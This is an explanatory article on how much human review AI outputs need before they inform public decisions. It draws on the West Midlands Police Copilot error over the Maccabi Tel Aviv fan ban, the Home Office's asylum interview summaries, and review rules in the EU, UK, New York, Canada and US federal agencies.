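# How much human review AI outputs need before they inform public decisions

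## AI outputs in public decisions and what human review of them can mean

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score applications, classify cases, summarise files, search for rules and draft documents. An *AI output* is anything these systems produce that an official may use. A *public decision* is a decision by a public body about a person, a group, a rule or the use of public money. Because AI outputs can be incomplete, wrong or out of date, public bodies that use them often promise *human review*, in which a person who can change or reject the output checks it before anyone uses it.

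A promise of human review can cover very different amounts of work. One caseworker may glance at a summary, while another compares it line by line with a fifty-page transcript, and an agency can truthfully report that a human reviewed both. Two British cases show how much review can vary. In one, a police force sent out a report without putting all of it through its own intelligence checks. In the other, a ministry checked every output during a trial and far fewer afterwards.

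### West Midlands Police and the Maccabi Tel Aviv ban

On 16 October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group advised the football club Aston Villa not to give visiting fans tickets for its home match against Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli side. Such groups bring together the council, the emergency services and event organisers to advise on safety, and this one had followed a recommendation from West Midlands Police. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the force to set out its evidence in writing, and the group met again on 24 October. The match was played on 6 November with no visiting fans in the ground.

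The police report for that second meeting listed Maccabi's most recent match in Britain as a game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such game took place. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated at the Home Secretary's request. Cooke (2026) reports in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that someone at the force told inspectors the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

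Anyone with a list of past fixtures could have caught the error. The person who ran the search could have looked the match up, as could the "silver" commander, the officer in charge of the tactical plan, who wrote the report. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material, but Cooke found that some of the report never passed through it and that the intelligence lead for the match took no part. The most senior officers approved the document anyway, and the advisory group then accepted it. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), MPs on the Home Affairs Committee said that the group should have pushed harder, since the events the police described were a matter of public record, and that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence".

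Another obstacle to review was that the force's leaders did not know they were looking at an AI output. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first disclose it to the chief constable, Craig Guildford. He told MPs in December that the match came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. A rule requiring review of AI outputs would not have helped here unless somebody had also recorded where the sentence came from. The police conduct watchdog is now investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. According to IOPC (2026), the staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has made no findings.

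The invented match mattered less to the ban than many headlines implied. The group reached its decision on 16 October, after oral briefings on 7 and 16 October and eight days before it saw the report. Cooke judged the 7 October briefing materially accurate apart from one discrepancy about burned flags, and found that the 16 October briefing did not repeat the errors in the force's written material. The report supported the later decision to stand by the ban. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons that the police intelligence "hardened" at this stage and the group upheld its recommendation (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

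AI material may still have had an earlier influence. The Home Affairs Committee found that a police letter of 10 October already contained questionable claims about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024, some of them gathered through an AI search. Cooke thought the errors in that letter would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose what to recommend.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report, and Copilot does not account for all of them. The report claimed that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed the Amsterdam disorder. Dutch commanders told inspectors the number was 1,200, and Guildford later described the report's figure as a "professional assumption". The report also claimed that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river, but the Dutch police knew of only one person in a canal, a Maccabi supporter. Cooke attributed the pattern to confirmation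 bias, because the force expected trouble from these fans and overstated whatever fitted that expectation. The force also had real evidence of danger, including high-confidence intelligence of local tension and of a call among some people in Birmingham to "arm themselves". Looking up the West Ham fixture would have removed one false sentence but probably would not have changed the recommendation. A reviewer who shared the force's expectations would also have had little reason to look it up.

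In its final report, the inspectorate asks chief constables for robust quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also calls for guidance telling advisory groups to declare any use of AI and to treat AI-generated material as always needing human verification. This leaves open what the person verifying the material should do.

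### The Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides asylum claims. Its caseworkers rely heavily on interview transcripts, which can exceed fifty pages. In 2024 it tested a language model that writes a short summary of each transcript. The pilot ran in two casework units for two periods of eight weeks. Sixty caseworkers used the summaries in the first period and 45 in the second, while another 15 worked without them in each period. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

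The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a trial in which technical specialists checked AI summaries for accuracy before any caseworker saw them. The specialists removed 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the ordinary way. Caseworkers with a summary got through the transcript 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. In a dip-sample, assessors re-examined a selection of finished decisions and found about the same proportion sound with and without summaries.

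The other figures have little data behind them. In the survey, 23% of users, about six caseworkers, were not fully confident in the summaries that had passed the specialists. Only 26 people answered, 43% of those asked. The second survey got six replies, and the Home Office set it aside. The Home Office chose the two units because they were available, and it did not publish the size of the dip-sample.

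The finding on decision quality has a more basic limit, because caseworkers in the pilot never received the summaries that specialists had marked as bad. The dip-sample therefore compares ordinary casework with casework that used screened summaries. It cannot show how caseworkers would handle defective summaries that nobody had flagged, which they would face in any rollout without the specialists.

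The summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026. Earlier that month Alex Norris, a Home Office minister, gave Parliament the department's account of its safeguards in two answers, both titled *Asylum*. The first, a written answer of 13 April (Norris, 2026), mostly concerns a companion tool, already in use, that searches and summarises the department's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. That tool had an inbox where caseworkers could report errors, continuing tests by specialists, and training, but no standard operating procedure. A week later, Norris (2026) replied to a question about error rates by quoting the pilot's 9% and 23% figures. The 23% measures how some users felt and is not an error rate.

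Norris (2026) gave the fullest description the day after launch, in a third answer also titled *Asylum*. He wrote that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks assess whether they considered every document. Evaluation and feedback arrangements for the summaries, modelled on those for the search tool, were still "being set out". He did not mention specialists screening each summary before use.

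Critics describe the same arrangements differently. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing co-written by a campaigner at the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, object that nobody requires caseworkers to verify an output against the original material. Both accounts can be true, because caseworkers can be required to read the transcript without being required to compare the summary with it. Those who read every page will still see whatever the summary left out. The safeguard therefore depends on caseworkers reading as carefully as they did before they had summaries, yet the department's main argument for the tool is that they now get through the transcript in a third less time. Some of that saving may be harmless, since users said the summary helped them orient themselves, but the pilot cannot show how much.

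In October 2026 the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported that Home Office specialists had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that the error rate in the department's samples was higher than in the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries checked, or 22%, failed. If the 203 were a random sample, the true rate would probably be between 17% and 28%, well above the pilot's 9%, though a different marking standard could explain part of the gap. The Home Office's public position has not changed. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation". The department has promised updated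 evaluations.

### Incomplete, wrong and out of date

What a reviewer needs in front of her depends on how the output has failed.

An *incomplete* output leaves out something that matters. For example, an asylum summary might record an arrest but omit the threat that followed it. Every sentence in the summary is true, so rereading it won't expose the gap. The reviewer has to open the source file, here the interview transcript. The pilot version made this harder than necessary because its summaries didn't cite the transcript passages they drew on. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple, and some users said they lost much of the potential time savings as a result.

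A *wrong* output states something false. A reviewer can catch a misreading of the file by checking the file. The West Ham match had no file behind it, so a reviewer needed evidence independent of the tool, such as a fixture list. The claims about Amsterdam had to be checked against the Dutch official reports, which police had. A second search with the same assistant would have been a poor substitute because it could return the same mistake.

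An *out of date* output used to be correct but no longer is. Neither case includes a documented example, but one could arise with the Home Office's search tool, which bases its answers on country policy notes. If officials had replaced a note, an accurate summary of the old version would still match its source, and a reviewer would find the problem only by checking the current version. The Home Office designed the tool so that caseworkers still have to open the full note, which helps if they open the version now in force.

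An instruction to "check the output" means little unless it specifies what to check the output against. A reviewer who has only the transcript can catch omissions and misreadings but will miss a change of policy.

### Levels of review

Agencies can ask for anything from no review to two people working through the same case. The main levels are listed below, from least to most work.

| Level | What a person does | What can get through |
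|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody checks the output | Every error |
| Sample afterwards | Checks a share of outputs after officials have used them | Errors outside the sample, and harm already done within it |
| Flagged outputs only | Checks the outputs that a rule or score picks out | Errors that raise no flag |
| Reading of each output | Reads every output and opens nothing else | Omissions, plausible falsehoods, old rules |
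| Check against the source | Compares every output with the file behind it | Errors in the file itself, and later changes in the rules |
| Independent judgement first | Forms a view from the evidence, then looks at the output | Mistakes that person and tool both make |
| Second reviewer | Repeats the check after a colleague | Mistakes that both reviewers make |

Checking a sample of outputs afterwards is "review" only in a loose sense, because the outputs have already informed decisions. It belongs with *correction afterwards*, which means finding and undoing errors through audits, complaints and appeals. Flagging outputs for review requires a *review threshold*, a level of stakes or estimated chance of error above which an output must go to a person.

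More work on review does not guarantee a better result. Carefully comparing a few well-chosen outputs with their sources may find more errors than quickly reading all of them. West Midlands Police had several senior people read the report, which is more review than many AI outputs will get, but none of them corrected the error about the West Ham match.

The asylum pilot is near the demanding end of the table because a specialist vetted each summary before a caseworker used it alongside the transcript. The operational tool gets much less checking, with specialists reviewing a tiny sample and the rest left to the caseworker. She could restore much of the protection by reading the transcript and forming her own view before opening the summary, but she would lose most of the time saving. Users in the pilot seem to have read the summary first, as an introduction to the case. None of the 11 caseworkers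 interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but self-reports are weak evidence of this given experimental findings on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence or to miss what it misses.

### Measuring what review achieves

Three quantities make it possible to compare these arrangements. The *review rate* is the share of outputs that a person checks. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects, counted among those she checks. *Residual error* is the share of all outputs still wrong after review. A reviewer can also do damage through a *false correction*, a change that makes a right output wrong. Write $e$ for the share of outputs wrong at the start, $r$ for the review rate, $c$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the share of right outputs that a reviewer spoils. If officials pick outputs for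 review at random, then

$$\text{residual error} = e(1 - rc) + (1 - e)rf$$

Take 1,000 summaries, 90 of them wrong, and suppose for illustration that reviewers catch two-thirds of the wrong summaries they check. Checking all 1,000 leaves 30 wrong, an error rate of 3%, or 3.9% if reviewers also introduce errors into 1% of the correct summaries. Checking a random tenth, without introducing errors, leaves 8.4% wrong. At a review rate of 0.3%, reviewers check only three summaries, and the error rate stays close to 9%. A sample that small can help estimate how often the tool fails, but it does little to protect people whose summaries are not checked.

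Review leaves fewer errors when the outputs to check are chosen well. If reviewers again check only 100 summaries, but a flag places 60 of the 90 wrong ones among them, they catch 40. Residual error then falls to 5%, for a tenth of the work of checking everything. With a useless flag, it is back at 8.4%. If reviewers catch almost none of the errors they see, even reviewing every output achieves almost nothing, which is roughly what happened with the West Ham match.

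Agencies can easily count how many AI outputs people review, but it is harder to know what share of the bad ones reviewers catch. In the Home Office's asylum pilot, specialists screened every summary and rejected 9%. That figure depends on both how many summaries were bad and how many of those the specialists caught. If they caught 90% of the bad summaries, then 10% of all summaries were bad and 1% got through. If they caught half, 18% were bad and 9% got through. To tell these cases apart, the Home Office would have needed a set of summaries whose faults it already knew.

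### Five views of how much review is enough

People disagree about how much review is needed, partly over values and partly over what reviewers and flags can do in practice. Some hold that a person must make every decision that significantly affects someone, however accurate the tool, because the people affected are entitled to a decision-maker who can hear them and answer for the result. Others would match review to the stakes, with close checking where a mistake could deprive someone of liberty, income or safety and little where it would be trivial or easy to reverse. A third group would have people review the outputs that measured error rates suggest are most likely to be wrong, and let the reliable ones through. Defenders of automatic decisions with later correction argue that, for large numbers of routine cases, a fast answer with a good route to appeal serves the public better than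 a wait for human review. Others doubt that human review is an effective safeguard, and want an agency to prove that its reviewers catch errors before it relies on them to make a tool acceptable.

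## The case for a human decision in every significant case

People who want an official to make every significant decision argue that when a state can cut off someone's income, it owes her more than a correct answer. It also owes her a decision by a person who will hear her account, weigh whatever is unusual in it and answer for the result. On this view, a benefits agency would owe each claimant this even if it had a tool that judged claims more accurately than its own staff, so the argument does not depend on how often AI outputs are wrong.

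Credit scoring assumes, as the EU's Court of Justice described it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), that a person will behave as others with comparable characteristics have. That may hold for 97 people in 100, but the other three have a grievance that improving the average does not resolve, because nobody looked at their individual cases. In attendance data, a claimant who missed three appointments because she was in hospital looks the same as one who chose not to go.

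Language models have weakened this part of the argument, because they can read a letter about a hospital stay and take it into account. They have done less to weaken the point about accountability. A tribunal can question an official about her reasons, and her managers can discipline her. A claimant who loses has at least been judged by someone with a duty to listen. On this view, deciding a case without hearing the claimant treats them as an item to be sorted, and a correct decision does not make up for the loss of dignity.

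New York State United Teachers (2025), a union that also has an interest in protecting jobs, argued that "actual human decision making must take precedent over automation" when public employees make potentially life-altering decisions. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, cites a government survey in which 91% of adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. Having concerns does not necessarily mean they want a ban.

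### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, comes close to making a human decision in every significant case a legal right. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that binds organisations whether or not anyone invokes the right. An organisation may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it.

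For public bodies, the obvious exception to the EU's rule is legal authorisation. A parliament can let a tax office decide automatically, provided the law also protects the people affected. The court held that these protections must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to challenge the decision. Even the EU's rule therefore allows a legislature to replace the human decision with a right to ask for one.

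The word "solely" suggests that organisations could also avoid the ban by putting a person at the end of the process. The SCHUFA case partly ruled this out. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for lenders. After a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The company gave her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

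On 7 December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that this conclusion rests on a German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

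Both companies were private, but the same reasoning should apply to a welfare office that refuses nearly everyone whom a risk score marks as suspect. An official's signature would not make those refusals human decisions. The court did not say how often people must depart from a score before it stops being the decision. A score followed in "almost all cases" is an easy example, but one followed in 80% of cases would be more open to dispute.

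### A New York rule that never took effect

The New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), known as the LOADinG Act, became law in December 2024. It barred state agencies from using an automated system to deliver state benefits, or for anything else that materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare, without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limitations, be trained to use it, and have authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions.

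Those terms set strict requirements for reviewers but are vaguer about what they review. The definition covers review, oversight and control of "the automated decision-making process", so an agency could have read it to mean supervising a system rather than considering each case.

No agency ever had to settle the point. The requirement was due to start a year after signature, but Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act amended* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment removing it on 14 February 2025. According to the Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, the sponsor's memorandum cited concerns that parts of the original law were unnecessarily burdensome. A second act restored some human review in December 2025, again with a delayed start. The bill repealing that second act (New York State Senate, 2026) became law on 13 February 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08831*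 (2026).

The surviving provisions mostly require an inventory of AI systems and some disclosure about tools used in employment decisions, and protect public employees. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes the law, now calls it a job-protection statute. The text supports that description, because it bars agencies from transferring employees' current duties to an AI system. That may keep some human decision-makers in their jobs until the protections expire in July 2028, but it gives a claimant no right to have any of them consider her case.

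### Britain's change from a ban to safeguards

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including Article 22. On 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules do not apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The Information Commissioner's Office described the change as moving "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

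A British public body may now let a system make many significant decisions alone. It must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for significant decisions that use sensitive information, such as data on health, religion or political opinions. To automate these, an organisation needs the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with either a contract or legal authority. Disability benefits and asylum claims nearly always involve this kind of data, so the new freedom is narrower in those fields. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI and Shoosmiths on human review after the change in the law, adds that automated decisions must still comply with equalities and administrative law.

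The amended *Data Protection Act 2018* sets parallel rules for law enforcement. Its safeguards there apply only to decisions with adverse effects, and ministers can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement. None of this law would have applied to the advice to keep Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans out of Villa Park, because it protects individuals whose personal data an organisation uses, and that advice concerned a crowd.

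People who want a human decision in every significant case worry mainly that a later review would come too late. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), which covers automated decision-making (ADM), distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens while an organisation is making a decision, from human *intervention*, which happens afterwards and only if the person asks. The organisation then has a month to act on the request, and can take two more if the case is complex. Someone wrongly refused housing support by an automated system might not be able to wait three months. She also has to understand the notice, see that something is wrong and feel able to complain, and the people who find that hardest are often the ones who most need the decision to be right.

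### The tests of meaningful human involvement

The safeguards apply only if a decision lacks *meaningful human involvement*, so a great deal now depends on what that phrase covers. The Act leaves it largely undefined. In draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator set out five tests for the person involved:

- She reviews the decision at a point where her review can have an actual impact on the outcome.
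- She has the ability to influence that outcome.
- She has discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- She has suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- She takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants organisations to apply these tests to every decision about a person and to record how the human took part. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement either. In the ICO's example of a decision that passes, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

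If a public body sends only flagged outputs to an official, and the rest take effect as significant decisions without her involvement, it is making automated decisions about everyone in the unflagged group and owes each of them the safeguards. This practice is now lawful in Britain, but the body could not truthfully describe the whole process as human decision-making.

The same process can also pass the tests in some cases and fail them in others. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on recruitment, describes a hiring manager who weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and responses but rejects another with a click because of a low score. A public agency could easily fall into the same habit, and in many services the people whose cases were settled with a click would have the most reason to want a hearing.

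The guidance was apparently still not final in mid-November 2026. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and a new body, the Information Commission, took over the regulator's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), the regulator's report on advertising published on 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice is to follow, and the regulator was still gathering evidence for it in the autumn, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). Agencies can plan around the five tests, but the wording may change.

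### Outputs that only inform a decision

An AI summary of an asylum interview can influence the result even though, unlike a score or recommendation, it does not point towards one. The caseworker still grants or refuses the claim herself, but the summary determines which parts of a long account she sees first, or sees at all.

The ICO's draft interprets "decision" broadly to include conclusions reached by analysis that may influence what someone does, so a summary arguably qualifies. This probably matters little as long as the caseworker's own part in the final decision is meaningful. The last of the five tests for meaningful involvement is the hardest to pass, because a caseworker who has read only the summary has full authority over the outcome but has considered only the facts that the model selected.

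The ICO does not specify that the reviewer must read the whole file, even when she intervenes after an automated decision. It tells organisations to give her access to all the relevant data and original facts and to have her consider the relevant data. European guidance that the ICO quoted in 2019 called for a "thorough assessment", which is also open to interpretation.

The right to be heard is a stronger reason for officials to read some documents themselves than others. An asylum interview is the claimant's hearing, so if the official who decides reads only a summary, even an accurate one, nobody with power over the claim has heard what the claimant said. The same reasoning applies to a benefit claimant's letter of explanation or a tenant's reply to an eviction notice. It is much weaker for background material such as policy notes, duplicate forms and correspondence between departments,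 where the official needs correct information but nobody is waiting to be heard.

There is reason to expect an official who relies on a model's summary to read more carefully than a minister with a briefing note. A junior who writes a summary can explain why she left something out and can get into trouble for it, whereas an official using a model's summary has nobody to ask. This is a response to the objection that senior officials have always decided cases on their juniors' summaries.

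The reasoning in SCHUFA is also harder to apply to summaries than to scores. An auditor can count how often officials follow a score, but a summary contains no recommendation to follow or reject. If it omits a threat and the caseworker refuses the claim, the record will contain a refusal that she chose freely, based on an account that lacked the most important fact.

### What the rule leaves open

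A rule that a human must decide specifies who makes the decision, but not how closely that person checks the AI output. Just Tech's *Co-opting or centering the human worker in the digital age*, a survey of American legislation, found bills requiring "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "oversight" or a human "final" decision-maker. An agency could meet several of these requirements with an official who spends twenty seconds on each case.

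Cost pushes agencies to spend less time reviewing each case. The Manhattan Institute cites researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, who estimated that British central government handles about 143 million highly automatable transactions a year. Saving one minute on each would free 1,200 person-years of work. By the same arithmetic, having a person spend five minutes on each would take 6,000 person-years of work every year. Many of these transactions are not significant decisions, so requiring human decisions only in significant cases would cost less, but the cost would still be substantial. An agency that cannot hire more staff can still formally have a human decide every significant case by cutting the time spent on each.

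Some evidence suggests that organisations overrate their own review. In a survey cited in the ICO's impact assessment, 84% of British organisations that had adopted AI said they checked automated outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. But Inside Privacy reports that when the ICO looked at recruitment tools, drawing partly on work with more than 30 employers, it concluded that many employers used the term "decision-support" for systems that often made the decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The two groups are not the same, and neither consists of public agencies, but the contrast is a reason not to take an agency's description of its own process at face value. The researcher Ben Green also argues that human oversight rules can lend legitimacy to flawed tools.

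Requiring a human decision in every significant case can also make decisions less accurate. If a tool were wrong in 2% of cases and officials in 5%, insisting on officials would mean 30 more wrong decisions in every thousand. Some people would lose money or a home because of those errors, so that everyone could have a hearing. Anyone who holds this view consistently has to accept that, which is easier for an asylum claim, where the decision depends heavily on the person's own account, than for a tax calculation. Britain's new law offers a compromise by letting people either accept the machine's decision or ask for a human one. Whether that is fair depends on how many people who would want a hearing never manage to ask.

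Supporters of this view have a good reply to the complaint that reviewers just rubber-stamp AI outputs. An official who approves whatever the system recommends has not made a decision, so an agency that relies on her approvals is breaking the rule that a human must decide. The ICO took this position in 2019, when it wrote that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a recommendation and needed the "authority and competence" to go against it. It also said that reviewers should be confident they will not suffer for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated.

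That answers the objection in principle, but an agency may struggle to tell whether its reviewer is attentive. If a tool is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it in 98% of cases and an inattentive one in nearly all of them. Both would have the same training certificates and the same written power to override the tool.

The current rules are weakest on time. The ICO's five tests include authority and training but not time, without which the other conditions are worth little. At the pace of the caseworkers who had no summaries in the asylum pilot, a caseworker can read five transcripts in a seven-hour day and do little else. If a manager assigns ten a day, even a well-trained caseworker cannot read them all properly. Anyone who believes that claimants have a right to a hearing should want the rule to include a limit on caseloads, along with the money to pay for it.

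## The case for matching review to the stakes

Few agencies have enough staff to review every case carefully, so most have to choose which cases get close attention. Supporters of matching review to the stakes would choose those where a mistake does the most harm. Someone whose disability benefit is wrongly stopped can lose her home, while a wrong change of address can usually be fixed with a phone call. Supporters would therefore check the benefit decisions carefully, even if that left nobody to check the address changes.

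Reviewing high-stakes outputs first can catch many more serious errors than reviewing at random. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a month. Of these, 1,000 propose stopping a benefit and 9,000 update an address, and 5% of each kind are wrong. Staff have time to check 1,000 outputs and catch two-thirds of the errors in them. If they pick outputs at random, they miss about 47 of the 50 wrong benefit decisions. If they check only the benefit decisions, they miss about 17, but they also miss 30 more wrong addresses than they would with random checks.

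Most government policy on AI outputs follows this reasoning. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has a checklist on human intervention that calls for more formal and robust oversight where people's rights are at high risk and accepts "lighter approaches" elsewhere (EDPS (2026)). Canada, the United States and the EU have all written rules based on this principle, but they identify high stakes differently. Canada adds up points, the United States considers how much a decision relies on the AI output, and the EU mainly uses a list.

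### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments that use software to make or support decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before launching a system, a department must complete a questionnaire. The current version, described in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how the department manages that risk, worth up to 77.

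The raw score is the sum of the risk points from six areas: the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15), the type of decision (8), its impact (52) and the data (55). A department deducts 15% from its raw score only if it earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points (62 or more). The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

| Level | Score | Human involvement | Peer review of the system |
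|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | System can decide alone; staff do quality assurance and can override it | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Same as Level I | At least one expert |
| III, high | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision and reviews the system's decisions or recommendations | At least one expert |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Same as Level III | At least two experts |

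The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The last two columns of the table follow the wording proposed for that amendment in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The previous version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, also required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The proposal added that people must review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness". Without that addition, an official could meet the rule while relying on an output she had never checked.

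Suppose a department wants to use AI to summarize disability benefit files, and its answers give a raw score of 95. That is 56% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. The score stays at 95 with 61 mitigation points but falls to 80.75, or 48%, with 62. That one extra point, perhaps for a better audit trail or another consultation, moves the system to Level II and removes the requirement for a person to make the final decision. The same can happen to any system with a raw score between about 86 and 99.

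Canada's levels measure the overall risk of a project, and the stakes for the person affected make up only about a third of the score. A department that gave the gravest possible answer to every question about the decision and its impact would collect 60 points, or 36% of the maximum. With no points from other areas, its system would be at Level II and could decide alone. This is unlikely in practice, because grave decisions usually involve personal data and vulnerable people, which add points elsewhere.

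Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, for example, describes an AI assistant to help with a large backlog of cases in which the government's Phoenix payroll system had paid federal employees wrongly. The assistant summarises a case, checks it against pay rules and recommends what to do, and a compensation agent then decides. On an earlier version of the questionnaire, the tool had a raw score of 54, which the mitigation deduction cut to 46, and it was rated Level II. The department chose to have agents make every decision, but the directive did not require it to.

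### "High-impact" AI in the United States

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set the rules for how American federal agencies use AI. Russell Vought issued the memorandum, known as M-25-21, as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, safety or access to government services.

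The test therefore covers both how serious the decision is and how much it depends on the AI output. The memorandum's definitions do not include "principal basis". A footnote says that AI can contribute to a high-impact decision without being high-impact itself, if the decision does not rest mainly on its output. An agency cannot remove a use from the high-impact category just by adding a human overseer, but it can argue that the overseer relies mostly on other evidence. The agency alone decides whether that is true, whereas judges settled a similar question in the SCHUFA case after hearing from both sides.

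To limit that discretion, the memorandum lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding eligibility for benefits, detecting benefit fraud, and assessing risk in immigration and asylum. An official who thinks a listed use does not qualify must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer. That officer also sets up the agency's process for deciding which uses are high-impact (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025).

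For high-impact uses, agencies must at least test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a remedy or appeal, and collect feedback. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment.

Under the brief requirement for human oversight, agencies must ensure oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable. The requirement doesn't specify what share of outputs to check or what to check them against. A footnote allows for safety mechanisms that have to act before anyone can approve them, which makes sense for a system that stops a train but gives a benefits office little guidance. People affected should also have access to "timely human review" and an appeal, when appropriate. An agency could arguably comply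 by supervising its system as a whole and having people review individual cases only after a complaint.

The memorandum also exempts small, short pilots that the Chief AI Officer certifies. The same officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

### What agencies did by April 2026

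Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on what 28 of them had done.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had done the most visible work, filling in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department identified a single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory listed the monitoring plan as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

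The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified a records management system from high-impact to not high-impact. The Energy Department did the same with Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which freed both from the minimum practices. The EPA's one deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements, even though under the memorandum, agencies had to stop using AI that did not comply.

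Waivers were rare. The Energy Department waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it had classified the tool as not high-impact and so should not have needed a waiver. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventories and did not answer FedScoop's questions, though some may have complied without publishing anything. Homeland Security was also working under a partial government shutdown, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had been preparing for similar rules since March 2024.

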